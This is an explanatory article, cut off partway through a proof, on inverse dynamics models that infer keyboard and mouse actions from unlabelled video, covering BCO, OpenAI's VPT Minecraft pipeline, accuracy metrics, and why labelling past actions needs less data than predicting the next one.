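# Inverse dynamics models for labelling actions in unlabelled human video

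## What is an inverse dynamics model, and what is it for?

An inverse dynamics model (IDM) infers which action someone took at a given moment from observations made before and after that moment. "Dynamics" means how actions change the world, and the model is "inverse" because it works from the change back to the action. Researchers use IDMs mainly to label actions in unlabelled video, so that a second model can learn to act by imitating the people filmed.

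Ordinary recordings don't include action labels. A screen capture of someone playing a game shows menus opening and blocks breaking, but the file contains no log of the keyboard and mouse. OpenAI, announcing its 2022 Minecraft work, contrasted this with text, where the next word that a language model learns to predict is already on the page. A few games are exceptions. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) point out in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* that online platforms have produced large datasets of chess, Go and StarCraft with the moves attached. For general computer use, there is far more unlabelled video than labelled. Standard Intelligence, a San Francisco company, reports in *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, its announcement of a computer-use model, that the largest open dataset of computer actions covers under 20 hours of video, while its own collection of screen recordings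 covers 11 million hours.

### Policies, inverse models and forward models

An observation is what a learner receives at one time step, here usually a video frame. It may show only part of the state of the world. For example, a game screen leaves out whatever is behind the player. An action is what the player does at that step, such as pressing keys, moving the mouse, or sending motor commands if the player is a robot. A policy is a model that chooses the next action from what it has observed so far. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines it more precisely as a mapping from the task and the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over actions.

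Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to get a policy from demonstrations. It uses supervised learning on pairs of observations and actions, training the model to assign high probability to the action the demonstrator took. It needs an action for every observation, so it cannot use video without action labels.

Now take a clip of T frames, o_1 to o_T, and let a_t be the action at step t. The two models estimate these probabilities:

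    policy:  p(a_t | o_1, ..., o_t)
    IDM:     p(a_t | o_1, ..., o_T)

They differ in one subscript. The policy sees only frames up to the present, because it has to act before later frames exist, and researchers call such a model causal. The IDM is non-causal. It works on finished recordings, so it can use every frame up to the end of the clip. Later frames often contain the evidence for an action. In Standard Intelligence's example, if a "K" appears in a document, the person very probably pressed the K key. Copying text is harder to label, because the Cmd+C only becomes identifiable once the pasted text appears, perhaps minutes later. Older papers mostly use a narrower IDM, p(a_t | s_t, s_{t+1}), which takes only the states immediately before and after the action. In both versions, an action that the IDM assigns to a frame is called a pseudo-label, to distinguish it from an action that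 software logged while the person was playing.

A third model in this family, the forward dynamics model, takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. The survey *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) defines it this way, and Zhu's usage agrees. Standard Intelligence calls its FDM-1 a "forward dynamics model", but the company trained it to predict the next action and it outputs key presses and mouse movements, so by the usual definitions it is a policy. Other work from 2026 uses "FDM" in its ordinary sense, so readers have to check whether a given model outputs an action or a state.

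### The recipe

The labelling method has three steps.

1. Record a fairly small amount of play with the actions logged, and train an IDM on it.
2. Run the IDM over a much larger body of unlabelled video, attaching a pseudo-label to each frame.
3. Train a policy on the result by behavioural cloning, as if the pseudo-labels were real.

For example, in a maze like the one analysed in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (Morin, Byeon and colleagues, 2026), a player moves a token around a grid with four arrow keys. Recording the token's positions and the keys pressed gives entries such as "(2,3) to (3,3), right" and "(5,1) to (4,1), left". Subtracting the first position from the second identifies the key, because a difference of (1,0) always goes with "right", (-1,0) with "left", and the two vertical differences with the other two keys.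 Morin and colleagues show that a linear classifier is enough to express this rule.

The IDM then labels a video of a stranger whose keypresses nobody logged. The token moves from (7,4) to (8,4), one square right, so the key was "right". The IDM can work this out even if the labelled recordings never included square (7,4), because it needs only the difference between the two positions. The policy then trains on the pair "(7,4), right" along with all the others. When the policy later plays, it has to produce "right" from (7,4) alone, without seeing the next square.

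(The example is this tidy partly because the experts in these mazes never walk into walls. A token pushed against a wall stays where it is, and the difference (0,0) fits more than one key.)

The grid IDM contains no information about where the exit is. That information is in the stranger's route, and it enters the policy only at the third step. The small labelled set supplies the effects of the keys, and the big unlabelled one supplies what people do with them. Baker and colleagues write the third step as a minimisation over the parameters of the policy π:

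    minimise  sum over t of  -log π(a_t | o_1, ..., o_t)
    where     a_t is drawn from p_IDM(a_t | o_1, ..., o_T)

This is the standard behavioural cloning loss, with the IDM's predicted action in place of the logged action. The IDM uses future frames to predict the label, but the policy trained on that label never receives them.

Morin and colleagues show that, in the ideal case, cloning inferred actions recovers the demonstrator's policy. If s is the current state and s' is the next one, unlimited video gives p(s' | s), how often the demonstrator goes from s to each s'. A perfect IDM gives p(a | s, s'). Multiplying the two gives p(a, s' | s), and summing over every s' leaves p(a | s), which is the demonstrator's policy. The proof needs unlimited labelled data as well as unlimited video, models expressive enough to fit both, and labelled and unlabelled recordings that come from the same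 distribution of behaviour. Hired players and strangers on the internet may well play differently, which would break the last condition. With a finite labelled set, the IDM makes mistakes, and the policy learns those mistakes too.

The same factorisation also allows an IDM to help control a machine without a separately trained policy. A video model predicts the next frame, the IDM infers the action that would produce it, and the machine executes that action. Morin and colleagues prove that this pairing and the labelling recipe yield the same policy when the video is unlimited. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes two further uses. An IDM can propose an action that leads from the current state towards a desired one, so a planner can choose subgoals and let the IDM choose the actions. Training an image encoder to predict the action between two frames also pushes it to discard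 visual details unrelated to the actions, such as drifting clouds.

### Behavioral Cloning from Observation

Most earlier approaches to demonstrations without actions used reinforcement learning instead of inferring the actions. Some rewarded the learner for reaching states like the demonstrator's. Others trained a discriminator network to distinguish the learner from the demonstrator and used its output as the reward. Both kinds require the learner to practise a lot in the environment after the demonstration is available.

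Inverse models offered a way around that. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) describes a 2017 system by Nair and colleagues in which the learner explored its environment, fitted an IDM to the log of its own actions, and then used the IDM to reproduce a single video demonstration step by step. The modern method followed in 2018, when Torabi, Warnell and Stone, in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, inferred the actions for a whole set of demonstrations and used them for ordinary behavioural cloning, which produces a general policy rather than a replay of one demonstration.

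Behavioral Cloning from Observation (BCO) trains an IDM without human-recorded actions. The learner first acts at random, records each of its own actions with the states before and after, and fits the IDM to these triples by maximum likelihood. The IDM then assigns the most likely action to each transition in the demonstrations, which contain only states, and behavioral cloning trains a policy on the labelled demonstrations. Torabi and colleagues also restricted the IDM to the part of the state that describes the learner's own body, excluding information such as a target's position, so that one IDM could serve many tasks.

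BCO needed far more random practice when the body was harder to control. It took 1,000 steps for balancing a pole on a cart, 5,000 for a simulated arm, and 500,000 for a simulated "ant" with eight action dimensions. With ten demonstrations, BCO did about as well on most of the tasks as methods that had access to the demonstrator's true actions, though it did worse on MountainCar, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Two of the rival methods needed at least 40 times as many interactions to reach the same performance. However, these were small simulated problems with states given as numbers, which are much simpler than raw video of a game.

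The basic version of BCO, BCO(0), stops there. In the iterated version, BCO(α), the learner runs its newly cloned policy, logs what happens, retrains the IDM on the new log, relabels the demonstrations and clones again. The number α sets the amount of new interaction in each round, as a fraction of the original random interaction. The loop is meant to shift the IDM's training data from random actions towards the kind of behaviour in the demonstrations, and in the 2018 experiments larger values of α improved the policy.

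### When the learner explores badly

The weakness is that the IDM's training data can only contain things the learner has managed to do. Random actions produce much of the possible behaviour in a small task, but almost none of it in Minecraft. Baker and colleagues note that collecting one wooden log, with the player already facing a tree, takes 60 attack actions in a row. They put a naive random policy's chance of success at one half to the power of 60, or roughly one in a billion billion. A recording of random play would therefore contain practically no wood collection or crafting that starts with wood, while web video contains plenty of both.

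Iterating doesn't necessarily fix this. If the IDM labels some stretch of the demonstrations badly, it needs examples of that stretch or something like it to improve, and these can only come from the policy. But the policy learned from the bad labels, so it may never reach that stretch. Baker and colleagues give this dependence as their reason for avoiding the iterated scheme.

Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2020) observed this failure in *Augmented Behavioral Cloning from Observation*. Their mazes run from the top left corner to the bottom right, so expert routes go mostly south and east, with an occasional move north or west to get around a wall. In 5×5 mazes, the IDM stopped predicting "north" and "west" after the first two rounds of iterated BCO. BCO retrains its IDM only on the policy's own runs, and the weak early policy had produced few usable examples of those moves. The policy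 then learned from labels that lacked them, and it ended up looping in places it could only leave by moving north or west.

On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert, BCO scored 0.883 in 3×3 mazes, -0.112 in 5×5 and -0.416 in 10×10. In the same table, plain behavioural cloning with the true actions scored below zero at every size, so something besides bad labels made these mazes hard to clone, and the IDM's lack of data can't be blamed for all of BCO's decline. The vanished predictions are better evidence that the IDM contributed, and so is the effect of the remedy. Monteiro and colleagues mixed some of the original random data back into each round and kept only the policy runs that reached the exit. This change alone raised the 5×5 score from -0.112 to 0.717, whereas adding an attention mechanism to the networks without changing the data gave -0.415. The remedy requires knowing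 which runs succeeded, and it still depends on random play having covered the rare actions.

Other work tried to reduce the amount of interaction needed. *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018) argues that learning the dynamics online can take a lot of data, especially when observations are high-dimensional. It instead starts by learning latent actions, which are codes for the change between frames that can be learned without action labels. It then uses a limited amount of interaction to match these codes to real controls.

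Baker and colleagues' solution in VPT, OpenAI's Minecraft project, was to collect the IDM's training data from people instead of the policy. They paid contractors to play the game normally while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements, trained the IDM on those recordings, and then held it fixed while the policy trained. People who know the game already chop wood and craft tools, so the IDM gets examples of these things from the start. A bad policy can no longer spoil its own labels, and the policy doesn't have to act in the environment at all during cloning. However, this method loses BCO's advantage of needing no recordings of human actions. Coverage also depends on the contractors, because if something common in the videos never came up in their sessions, the policy's own play will not fill the gap. Baker and colleagues judged that contractors reach "most relevant parts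 of the state space", and that an IDM would need far fewer labelled hours than a policy trained on the same recordings.

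## How did OpenAI turn Minecraft videos into a policy?

OpenAI chose Minecraft partly because so many people record themselves playing it. Players gather materials in a randomly generated world of blocks and craft them into tools for gathering harder materials. They start with wood, hitting a tree until it drops a log. They then turn logs into planks and planks into a crafting table, which they need for most other recipes.

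Earlier Minecraft projects had made the game easier for machines by lowering the frame rate and adding macros, single commands that crafted an item or struck a series of blows. Baker and colleagues kept the human controls, a keyboard and mouse, at 20 steps a second. The people in the videos, the hired players and the finished policy therefore all used much the same interface.

### From 270,000 hours of video to 70,000

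OpenAI's researchers searched the web for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and "let's play minecraft episode 1", plus a few in other languages. They wanted footage of survival mode, in which a player starts with nothing, preferably with one person playing on a computer with the game's default look. They then used a list of banned words to remove videos whose title or description mentioned things such as games consoles, "multiplayer", "timelapse" or "animation". Console players use a controller, so their footage contains no key presses or mouse movements to infer. The filtering left about 270,000 hours of video.

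Much of this footage was still unsuitable because some videos had a streamer's face, a logo or a subscribe button over the picture, and some switched to other game modes or other games. To find clean footage of survival mode, Baker and colleagues paid five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to sort 8,800 frames into clean survival play, survival play with overlays, and everything else. The workers could recognise survival mode by the health hearts and hunger drumsticks at the bottom of the screen, which creative mode lacks. CLIP, an existing OpenAI image model, turned each frame into a list of 1,024 numbers, and the team trained a support vector machine, a simple kind of classifier, to separate clean frames from the rest using those numbers.

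The classifier labelled three frames per second of video. The team kept only videos in which at least 80% of those frames passed, so a video with a face in the corner throughout would be excluded. They then smoothed the results over seven frames, so that one stray result wouldn't split a clip in two, and kept clean stretches of at least five seconds. This left about 70,000 hours, roughly a quarter of what the search had found.

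Baker and colleagues filtered out the messy footage mainly to save computation. They thought a big enough model with enough data would probably have coped with it. Even the clean footage varied, because players choose their own graphics settings, as they point out in the conference version of the paper. The same forest can look quite different from one channel to the next.

### The recorded players

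The labelled data came from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. OpenAI took applications for a day, picked ten people at random, and later added others from the same pool and by referral. They didn't need any experience of Minecraft. Each installed a modified version of the game that recorded 20 times a second, saving the picture to a video file and the keys and mouse movements to a log. This version fixed the resolution, brightness and field of view, and stopped players from changing the graphics settings.

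At first, Baker and colleagues asked the players only to play normally. According to the notes released with the recordings, the team later asked for at least half of each person's uploads to come from the first 30 minutes of a new world, and for extra sessions spent mostly chopping trees. They trained the IDM on 1,962 hours of general play and tree-chopping, although later tests suggested that about 100 hours might have been enough.

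Steering the players like this harms an IDM less than it would harm a policy. A policy cloned from hours of tree-chopping would chop too many trees, but the IDM learns only what the controls do. Baker and colleagues therefore considered any labelled play suitable for training it.

### Inside the inverse dynamics model

The IDM takes 128 consecutive frames, or 6.4 seconds of play, and predicts the actions for all of them at once. The team shrank each frame to 128 by 128 pixels, the smallest size at which they could still make out what was in the game's menus. The network has about 0.5 billion trainable weights and processes a clip in four stages.

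1. A temporal convolution combines each frame with the two before it and the two after it. It has a width of five frames in time and one pixel in space, so it compares the same pixel across a quarter of a second.
2. A ResNet, a standard design for image recognition, processes each of the resulting frames separately, and further layers compress each one to 4,096 numbers.
3. Four transformer blocks allow every frame to draw on the other 127. The attention is unmasked, meaning that it runs backwards and forwards in time. A language model uses a mask to hide the later words.
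4. Separate output heads give the answer. Each of the 20 keys and mouse buttons has a head that decides between pressed and not pressed. Two more heads choose among 11 sizes of mouse movement, one horizontally and one vertically.

Baker and colleagues found the first stage extremely important. Without it, the network has to compress each frame separately before comparing them, so it can easily lose a small shift between neighbouring frames.

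The 11 bins for mouse movement are narrow for small movements and wide for large ones. In ordinary play, the mouse turns the player's view, and a rough turn is good enough. When a menu is open, the mouse moves a cursor, and the player has to move it precisely to drag an item into a particular slot.

The training loss sums the negative log-likelihood of the logged action across all the heads. The team also altered the colours of the clips at random and tilted, stretched or shifted them slightly. They applied the same changes to all 128 frames of a clip, which keeps the motion between frames intact. Training took four days on 32 A100 GPUs.

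### Why only the middle 64 frames count

The IDM has less context for its predictions near the ends of a clip. The last frame has no later frames, so the IDM must predict its action from the past alone, as a policy does. The frames just before it have only a few later frames, and the first frames have few or no earlier ones.

The team therefore moved the 128-frame window along each video in steps of 64 frames and kept only the labels from its centre. Counting from frame 0:

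    window 1:  frames   0-127   keep labels for  32-95
    window 2:  frames  64-191   keep labels for  96-159
    window 3:  frames 128-255   keep labels for 160-223

The kept stretches join without gaps. Each frame whose label is kept has at least 32 frames (1.6 seconds) of context on either side, except near the start and end of a video. However, the IDM has to process nearly every frame twice, and 70,000 hours of video at 20 frames a second is about 5 billion frames.

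The window also prevents a label from depending on anything that happens more than 4.75 seconds after the action. That is long enough to identify a jump or a swing of an axe, but not an action whose effect shows up minutes later, as in Standard Intelligence's example of copied text.

### What the accuracy figures measure

On contractor recordings kept out of training, the best IDM reached 90.6% keypress accuracy, and an R² of 0.97 for mouse movement.

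Baker and colleagues report 90.6% keypress accuracy for all keys together. Keypress accuracy is the share of predictions that match the log. The result is far stronger if a frame counts as correct only when the whole combination of keys is right than if each key counts separately. Most of the 20 keys and buttons are up at any moment, so if each counts separately, a model that always predicts "nothing pressed" is already 90% correct on a frame where the player holds down two. If the whole combination must be right, that model is correct only on frames with no keys down. These make up at least 35% of frames, because people neither press anything nor move the mouse on 35% of them.

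Under either count, frequent situations dominate the average and rare keys hardly affect it. *Pixels to Keys*, an NVIDIA study (Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues, 2026), criticises VPT and later projects for relying on such averages. The study's own IDM for the action game Cyberpunk 2077 reached 91.1% accuracy over five keys, very close to VPT's figure. The study also reports an F1 score for each key, which combines the share of predicted presses that were real with the share of real presses that the model detected. It gives no credit for correctly leaving a key unpressed. The forward key scored 0.79, the key for moving right 0.54, and the space bar 0.47. This IDM was trained on only about an hour of recordings, so its low scores are not evidence that VPT's IDM is weak on the same keys. But they show that an IDM can reach 91% accuracy while missing many presses or predicting many that didn't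 happen.

Accuracy also doesn't show whether an IDM infers actions from the frames or has learned the players' habits. In the racing game Trackmania, Pillai and colleagues' best IDM had F1 scores of 0.92 for accelerating and 0.87 for steering in either direction. A policy trained to play the same game, without access to future frames, typically scored about 0.9 and 0.8. The researchers suspect that their IDM had partly learned what drivers usually do, but they want more evidence before relying on this explanation.

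Per-key scores exist for Minecraft too, but they are hard to interpret. Pillai and colleagues cite F1 values from about 0.50 for dropping an item to about 0.80 for moving forward or back. These come from an evaluation of MineWorld, a model that generates Minecraft video in response to commands. According to *Matrix-Game* (2025), a similar project, the procedure uses an IDM to infer actions from the generated video and then compares them with the commands. A low score can therefore mean that the IDM inferred the wrong action or that the generator failed to carry out the command.

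The mouse figure uses a different measure. If y is the true movement, ŷ the predicted one and ȳ the average movement, then

    R² = 1 - sum of (y - ŷ)² / sum of (y - ȳ)²

A value of 0.97 means that the squared error is 3% of what it would be if the IDM always guessed the average. Because the errors are squared, large movements affect the score most. One quick turn of the view can outweigh many of the small nudges that bring a cursor to the right slot, so the IDM could misjudge many nudges and still score 0.97.

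OpenAI measured both figures on held-out recordings from the same modified game, with the same fixed graphics settings, as the training recordings. It could not measure them on web videos, which have no action log to compare with, so the evidence that those labels were good enough is indirect. The policy learned to craft, which involves dragging items around menus, and it could hardly have done so if the labels for menu frames had been mostly wrong.

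OpenAI released the IDM, and other researchers now use it as a measurement tool, though their opinions of it differ. *Matrix-Game* cites the two headline figures as evidence that the IDM is reliable. *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-training* (2025) removes menu frames and motionless scenes from its data, on the grounds that the IDM cannot process them. *WorldRoamBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated game worlds, describes IDM-based checks as highly accurate in Minecraft but limited to that game. Excluding menus is consistent with VPT's success at crafting, because a policy can average out many wrong labels over thousands of hours, whereas scoring a single 16-frame clip requires correct labels for that clip.

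### Taking the future away

The policy uses nearly the same network as the IDM. Baker and colleagues removed the temporal convolution, since it mixes in two later frames, and masked the attention so that the policy processes each frame using only that frame and earlier ones. They also let the policy use stored information from earlier stretches of the same video.

The first cloned policies mostly stood still. They often produced a null action, with no key pressed and no mouse movement, on more than 95% of frames. People do so on 35% of frames, because they are waiting for something in the game, pausing between actions, or fetching a glass of water. A plausible reason for the policies' longer pauses is that when nothing happens, the next frame looks the same as the last, and in the recordings, players who are in the middle of a pause usually stay paused.

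The remedy was to delete null frames from the training data. Baker and colleagues compared deleting all of them, only runs of three or more, only runs of 21 or more, and none. Deletion generally increased crafting. Removing runs of three or more worked slightly better than the other settings, but the team learned this only after training their largest models with every null frame removed, and they lacked the resources to repeat everything. The VPT foundation model was therefore trained without any frames that the IDM had labelled as null, even though a Minecraft player sometimes has to wait, for example while a furnace smelts ore.

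### Choosing keys together

The IDM's separate output heads would work badly in a policy because they decide on each key independently. In an example from Baker and colleagues, half of all players would walk forward and attack, and the other half would step left and drop an item. A policy with separate heads can only assign 50% to each of the four keys, so it produces all 16 combinations equally often. It does something a player would have done only one time in eight, and one time in 16 it does nothing.

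An IDM rarely has this problem because it sees the frames that follow an action, whereas the policy has to choose before they exist. If later frames show the player further forward with a damaged block in front, "left and drop" is no longer a serious possibility, so the heads can be independent without producing contradictory actions.

The obvious solution is to treat every combination of keys and mouse movements as one option and choose among them. With 20 keys and 11 × 11 mouse movements there would be over 120 million options, and the output layer alone would need about 500 billion parameters, a thousand times the size of the whole policy. However, many combinations are pointless. Pressing forward and back together leaves the player in place, for instance. Baker and colleagues merged the keys that exclude one another and reduced the mouse to a yes-or-no choice:

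    forward, back or neither               3
    left, right or neither               × 3
    sprint, sneak or neither             × 3
    one of nine item slots, or none      × 10
    use, drop, attack, jump (on or off)  × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2
    mouse moves or stays still           × 2
    open or close the inventory          + 1

The paper gives the total as 8,461 classes, but these factors multiply to 8,641, so the printed number probably has two digits swapped. If the chosen class includes a mouse movement, a second head picks one of the 121 combinations of horizontal and vertical movement. The policy can therefore model how key presses relate to whether the mouse moves, but not fully how they relate to the direction it moves.

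In the game, this version gathered and crafted about as much as a version with independent keys, but it produced fewer null actions. The independent version still produced many of them, even though its training data contained none. When each key is more likely to be up than down, choosing keys independently will often leave them all up at once.

The final training run went through the 70,000 hours of video 30 times and took about nine days on 720 V100 GPUs. Baker and colleagues note that the computation for the IDM was negligible in comparison.

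### Playing without further training

The team then ran the VPT foundation model zero-shot in ordinary survival worlds, without giving it a task. It played 2,500 episodes of 60 minutes, each with 72,000 consecutive actions. If the character died, it lost its possessions, reappeared near the starting point and carried on.

The model chopped down trees for logs, made planks and sticks, and sometimes made a crafting table. It swam, crossed uneven ground, hunted animals, killed zombies at night, and ate berries and mushrooms. It made dyes from flowers and found villages, where it took rare items from chests. It also learned "pillar jumping", which OpenAI describes as a common habit among players, who climb by repeatedly jumping and placing a block beneath themselves. Nobody programmed any of this or rewarded the model for it. By contrast, a model that started from random weights and trained with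 reinforcement learning never collected logs reliably, even when rewarded for doing so.

The model was slow, though. It averaged 0.19 crafting tables per hour, against 5.44 for OpenAI's contractors. That is one table about every five hours, while a proficient player needs around 50 seconds, or 970 consecutive actions, to make one. The model also never made wooden tools, which are the next step in the game.

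The comparison with the contractors reflects more than skill, because the model had no instruction to make crafting tables. It imitated web players in general, many of whom had presumably built a table before the filmed moment and were doing something else. Still, every player in a new survival world needs a table, so this can hardly explain a gap of nearly 30 to 1.

Baker and colleagues found signs that the game's appearance contributed to the problem. Throughout training, the policy got better at predicting the IDM's labels on web video it had not trained on. On the contractors' recordings, which have true labels, its predictions began to worsen after 7 of the 30 passes through the data. The contractors may play differently from people on the web, or the web footage may look different. The policy did not gather or craft noticeably less over the same period, so its prediction error was a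 poor guide to how well it played.

The team also trained smaller policies, with 71 million and 248 million parameters, for 15 passes instead of 30. The largest policy best predicted the labels on web video, but the smallest played best zero-shot and even made a few wooden tools. After further training on recordings of contractors building houses, the order reversed and the largest policy played best.

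Baker and colleagues suggest that the large policies had overfitted to the visual peculiarities of web video. The zero-shot test ran on the same game engine as the contractors' recorder, so its picture differed slightly from the web videos, and a little training on contractor footage corrected for this. They call the evidence inconclusive, and the unequal training lengths make it harder to judge. If they are right, the rate of 0.19 tables an hour understates what the largest model had learned from the videos.

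## Why is it easier to infer a past action than to predict the next one?

VPT only makes sense if an IDM needs far fewer labelled hours than a policy. Otherwise OpenAI could have trained a policy directly on its contractors' labelled play and ignored the web videos. Baker and colleagues conjectured that an IDM would need fewer because, in most settings, the mechanics of an environment are much simpler than the range of things people do in it. A Minecraft player at the edge of a forest might chop a tree, chase a pig, or turn round and go home. A policy has to estimate the chances of each from past frames alone, which amounts to guessing what the player intends. The IDM also has the later frames. If they show a block of wood starting to crack, it only needs to have learned that the attack button causes this.

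To test the conjecture, the team trained a policy and an IDM on increasing amounts of the same contractor recordings. The IDM needed roughly a hundredth of the recordings to predict the logged actions as well as the policy did. It also improved faster as the amount of data increased.

Because the policy lacked the IDM's temporal convolution, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the future frames. The team also trained each model only once, although chance is unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap. A bigger complication is that players in the same situation do different things, which causes some prediction error that more recordings would not remove. The hundredfold figure may therefore combine two effects: the policy learns more slowly, and there is a lower limit on how well any policy could predict.

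### A definition of "easier"

Morin and colleagues separate the two effects by using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If p is the true distribution over actions and q is a model's estimate of it, then

    KL(p ‖ q) = sum over a of  p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) )

The KL divergence is zero when p and q are equal, and grows as q gives too little probability to actions that are likely under p. If a player turns left half the time, a policy that gives a left turn a 50% probability has a KL divergence of zero. The policy will still often guess the next turn wrong, but the KL divergence measures only how far its probabilities are from the true ones.

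Write π* for the demonstrator's true policy, h* for the true IDM, and π̂_BC and ĥ for the versions that two networks learn from the same labelled recordings. Morin and colleagues' claim is that, for most sizes of the labelled set, it is highly likely that

    average KL(h* ‖ ĥ)  <  average KL(π* ‖ π̂_BC)

Morin and colleagues suggest that the IDM can be easier to learn than the demonstrator's policy because the true IDM is often a simpler function and often less random. These advantages could outweigh the IDM's larger input, since it takes two states where the policy takes one, and a model with more inputs usually needs more data.

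### Mazes and arrow keys

They tested the first cause in mazes of 10×10, 20×20 and 50×50 squares, each with a fixed exit. For each maze they trained small and large models on varying fractions of the squares. When the input was the token's coordinates, the small model was a linear classifier and the large one was a network with five hidden layers. When the input was a picture of the maze, both were convolutional networks, the small one with one layer and the large one with five.

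Morin and colleagues let the IDM choose moves by giving it the demonstrator's true next square, as if a model had already learned from unlimited video where the demonstrator goes. The experiment therefore leaves out learning the route from video and compares only how many labels each method needs.

The small IDM reached perfect accuracy in every maze once it had enough labels. The small policy never did, even when its training data covered every square. The large policy could reach perfect accuracy, but with few labels it did worse than the small IDM, and the gap widened as the mazes grew. The policy has to more or less memorise the route, which is longer and more complicated in a larger maze, while the IDM only has to learn what the four arrow keys do, which is the same in a maze of any size.

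With coordinates, the IDM's rule is the subtraction described earlier for the maze player. The rule for pictures is almost as simple. Morin and colleagues prove that a single convolutional layer with one 3×3 filter for each direction is enough. Each filter compares the same small patch in the two pictures and responds most strongly where the token has moved in that filter's direction.

According to statistical learning theory, learning from a smaller family of functions takes less data because the family contains fewer wrong rules that happen to fit a few examples. The IDM can use a small family because the right rule is in it. A policy restricted to the same family would be wrong however much data it had, because the rule it needs is outside that family.

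However, this doesn't explain why the large IDM also beat the large policy in the mazes, even though the IDM's network can represent more functions than the policy's. Morin and colleagues hypothesise that this happens because of the "simplicity bias" of neural networks. When many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, training tends to find one that computes a fairly simple function, which helps if the true function is simple. Researchers don't fully understand where this bias comes from.

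Changing the exit's position between runs makes the policy's task even harder. In a 10×10 maze with varying exits, a policy that didn't receive the exit's location could not reach perfect accuracy even after training on every possible transition, since the correct move depends on where the player is heading. An IDM without that information did reach perfect accuracy, because a token that has moved one square right shows that the player pressed "right", wherever the player was heading. Given the exit's location, the policy also reached perfect accuracy with enough data, but it needed more labels than the IDM. Adding the location to the IDM's inputs did not help, and with few labels the IDM did better without it.

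The advantage depends on actions having visible effects. In a variant of the 50×50 maze, the token sometimes stayed where it was regardless of the key pressed. After such a step the two states are identical, so the best guess is whatever key the demonstrator usually presses on that square. For those steps, the true IDM is the same as the demonstrator's policy, and so just as complicated. The IDM still needed fewer labels than cloning as long as the token sometimes moved. When it never moved, the two methods performed the same. NVIDIA's researchers suspected that their IDM for the racing game Trackmania had partly learned drivers' habits, possibly for the same reason.

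### One bit or none

The second cause concerns entropy, which measures how unpredictable a choice is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. H(a|s) is the average entropy of the action when only the current state s is known, and H(a|s,s') is the average entropy when the next state s' is also known.

Suppose a player crosses an open grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. Away from the edges, moving right and moving down are equally good, and the player picks between them at random.

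    before the move:  H(a | s)     = -(½ · log₂ ½ + ½ · log₂ ½) = 1 bit
    after the move:   H(a | s, s') = -(1 · log₂ 1)              = 0 bits

When two actions are equally likely, the policy can only guess which comes next, but the IDM can infer which was taken from the state that followed. In general, the entropy of the action given both states, H(a|s,s'), is never more than its entropy given the current state alone, H(a|s), because extra information cannot make a choice less predictable on average. The two are equal only when the next state reveals nothing more about the action, as with a token that never moves whichever action is taken.

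Randomness makes learning slower because each example reveals less. If a key always has the same effect, a few recordings may be enough to learn it. If a player chooses between two moves at random, it takes many more recordings to estimate how often the player makes each move. Even after a hundred recordings of a player who is equally likely to make either move, the estimate is typically off by about five percentage points.

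Morin and colleagues ran this experiment on a 20×20 grid with three demonstrators, who differed in how likely they were to go right instead of down. Each supplied 26 runs of 38 moves, or 988 transitions. Plain cloning trained a policy on only the labelled fraction of these. The IDM trained on the same fraction, then labelled all 988 transitions to train a second policy. The researchers counted a run as a success only if the policy reached the far corner in 38 moves, the minimum possible. With few labels, cloning succeeded less often with more random demonstrators, while the success rate fell much less with IDM labelling.

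Noisy labels may be only part of the reason. A more random player also visits more of the grid, which has about 35 billion shortest routes from corner to corner, so a small labelled sample covers a smaller share of the squares a policy might land on. This hardly affects the IDM, because a move to the right looks the same on every square. The experiment changes the player's randomness and the spread of squares together, so it can't show how much each contributes.

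A group at Microsoft reached a similar conclusion using variance instead of entropy. Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?*, consider models that output one best estimate of the action and are scored by squared error. On the open grid, let "right" be 1 and "down" be 0. The policy's best estimate is ½, which gives a squared error of ¼ every time. An IDM that knows the next square has an error of zero. For the best possible policy and the best possible IDM, the general formula is

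    policy's error - IDM's error
        = average over s of  Var over s' of  E[a | s, s']

The right-hand side is the part of the variance in people's actions that the next state explains. A variance can't be negative, so the best IDM is never worse than the best policy.

Schäfer and colleagues estimated this quantity from recordings of a person steering through two-dimensional rooms to a series of goals. It was large around the goals, where the player's movements varied most, and small elsewhere. When the researchers gave their trained IDM different possible next positions, its predicted action changed near the goals. In other places the prediction stayed almost the same, much as an ordinary policy's would. An IDM's advantage over a policy can therefore come from a fairly small part of a recording.

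### Two ways to the same policy

Accurate labels are useful only if they produce a good policy. To see how the IDM's errors affect the policy, suppose that 70% of players at a fork in a maze go right and 30% go down, and that the IDM assigns 90% probability to the correct key and 10% to the other.

In 100 filmed visits to the fork, players go right 70 times and down 30 times. On average, the IDM labels 63 of the 70 visits "right" and mislabels 3 of the 30 as "right", which gives 66 "right" labels and 34 "down" labels. Behavioural cloning achieves its lowest loss when the policy's probabilities match the frequencies of the labels, so the policy learns to go right 66% of the time.

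Pairing the IDM with a next-frame predictor gives the same result. The predictor learns from the video that players move to the right-hand square 70% of the time, so the pair outputs "right" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%.

With v*(s'|s) for how often demonstrators go from s to s', both methods give

    π̂(a | s) = sum over s' of  v*(s' | s) · ĥ(a | s, s')

Labelling does this averaging during training, while the frame predictor does it during play. The two methods agree only if there is unlimited video, the networks can represent the right functions, and training finds the best solution. With less video, the frame predictor and the policy can each make different errors, so the two methods can give different results.

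### How wrong the policy can be

Morin and colleagues prove that in this limit the policy's average KL error is at most the IDM's. They do this by comparing two distributions over pairs of an action and a next state.

1. Fix a state s. The demonstrator produces the pair (a, s') with probability P = v*(s'|s) · h*(a|s,s'). In the labelled video, the same pair appears with probability Q = v*(s'|s) · ĥ(a|s,s').
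2. The KL divergence from P to Q depends on the ratio P/Q. The factor v* is in both and cancels, leaving h*/ĥ. So KL(P ‖ Q) is the IDM's KL error in state s, averaged over the next states that follow.
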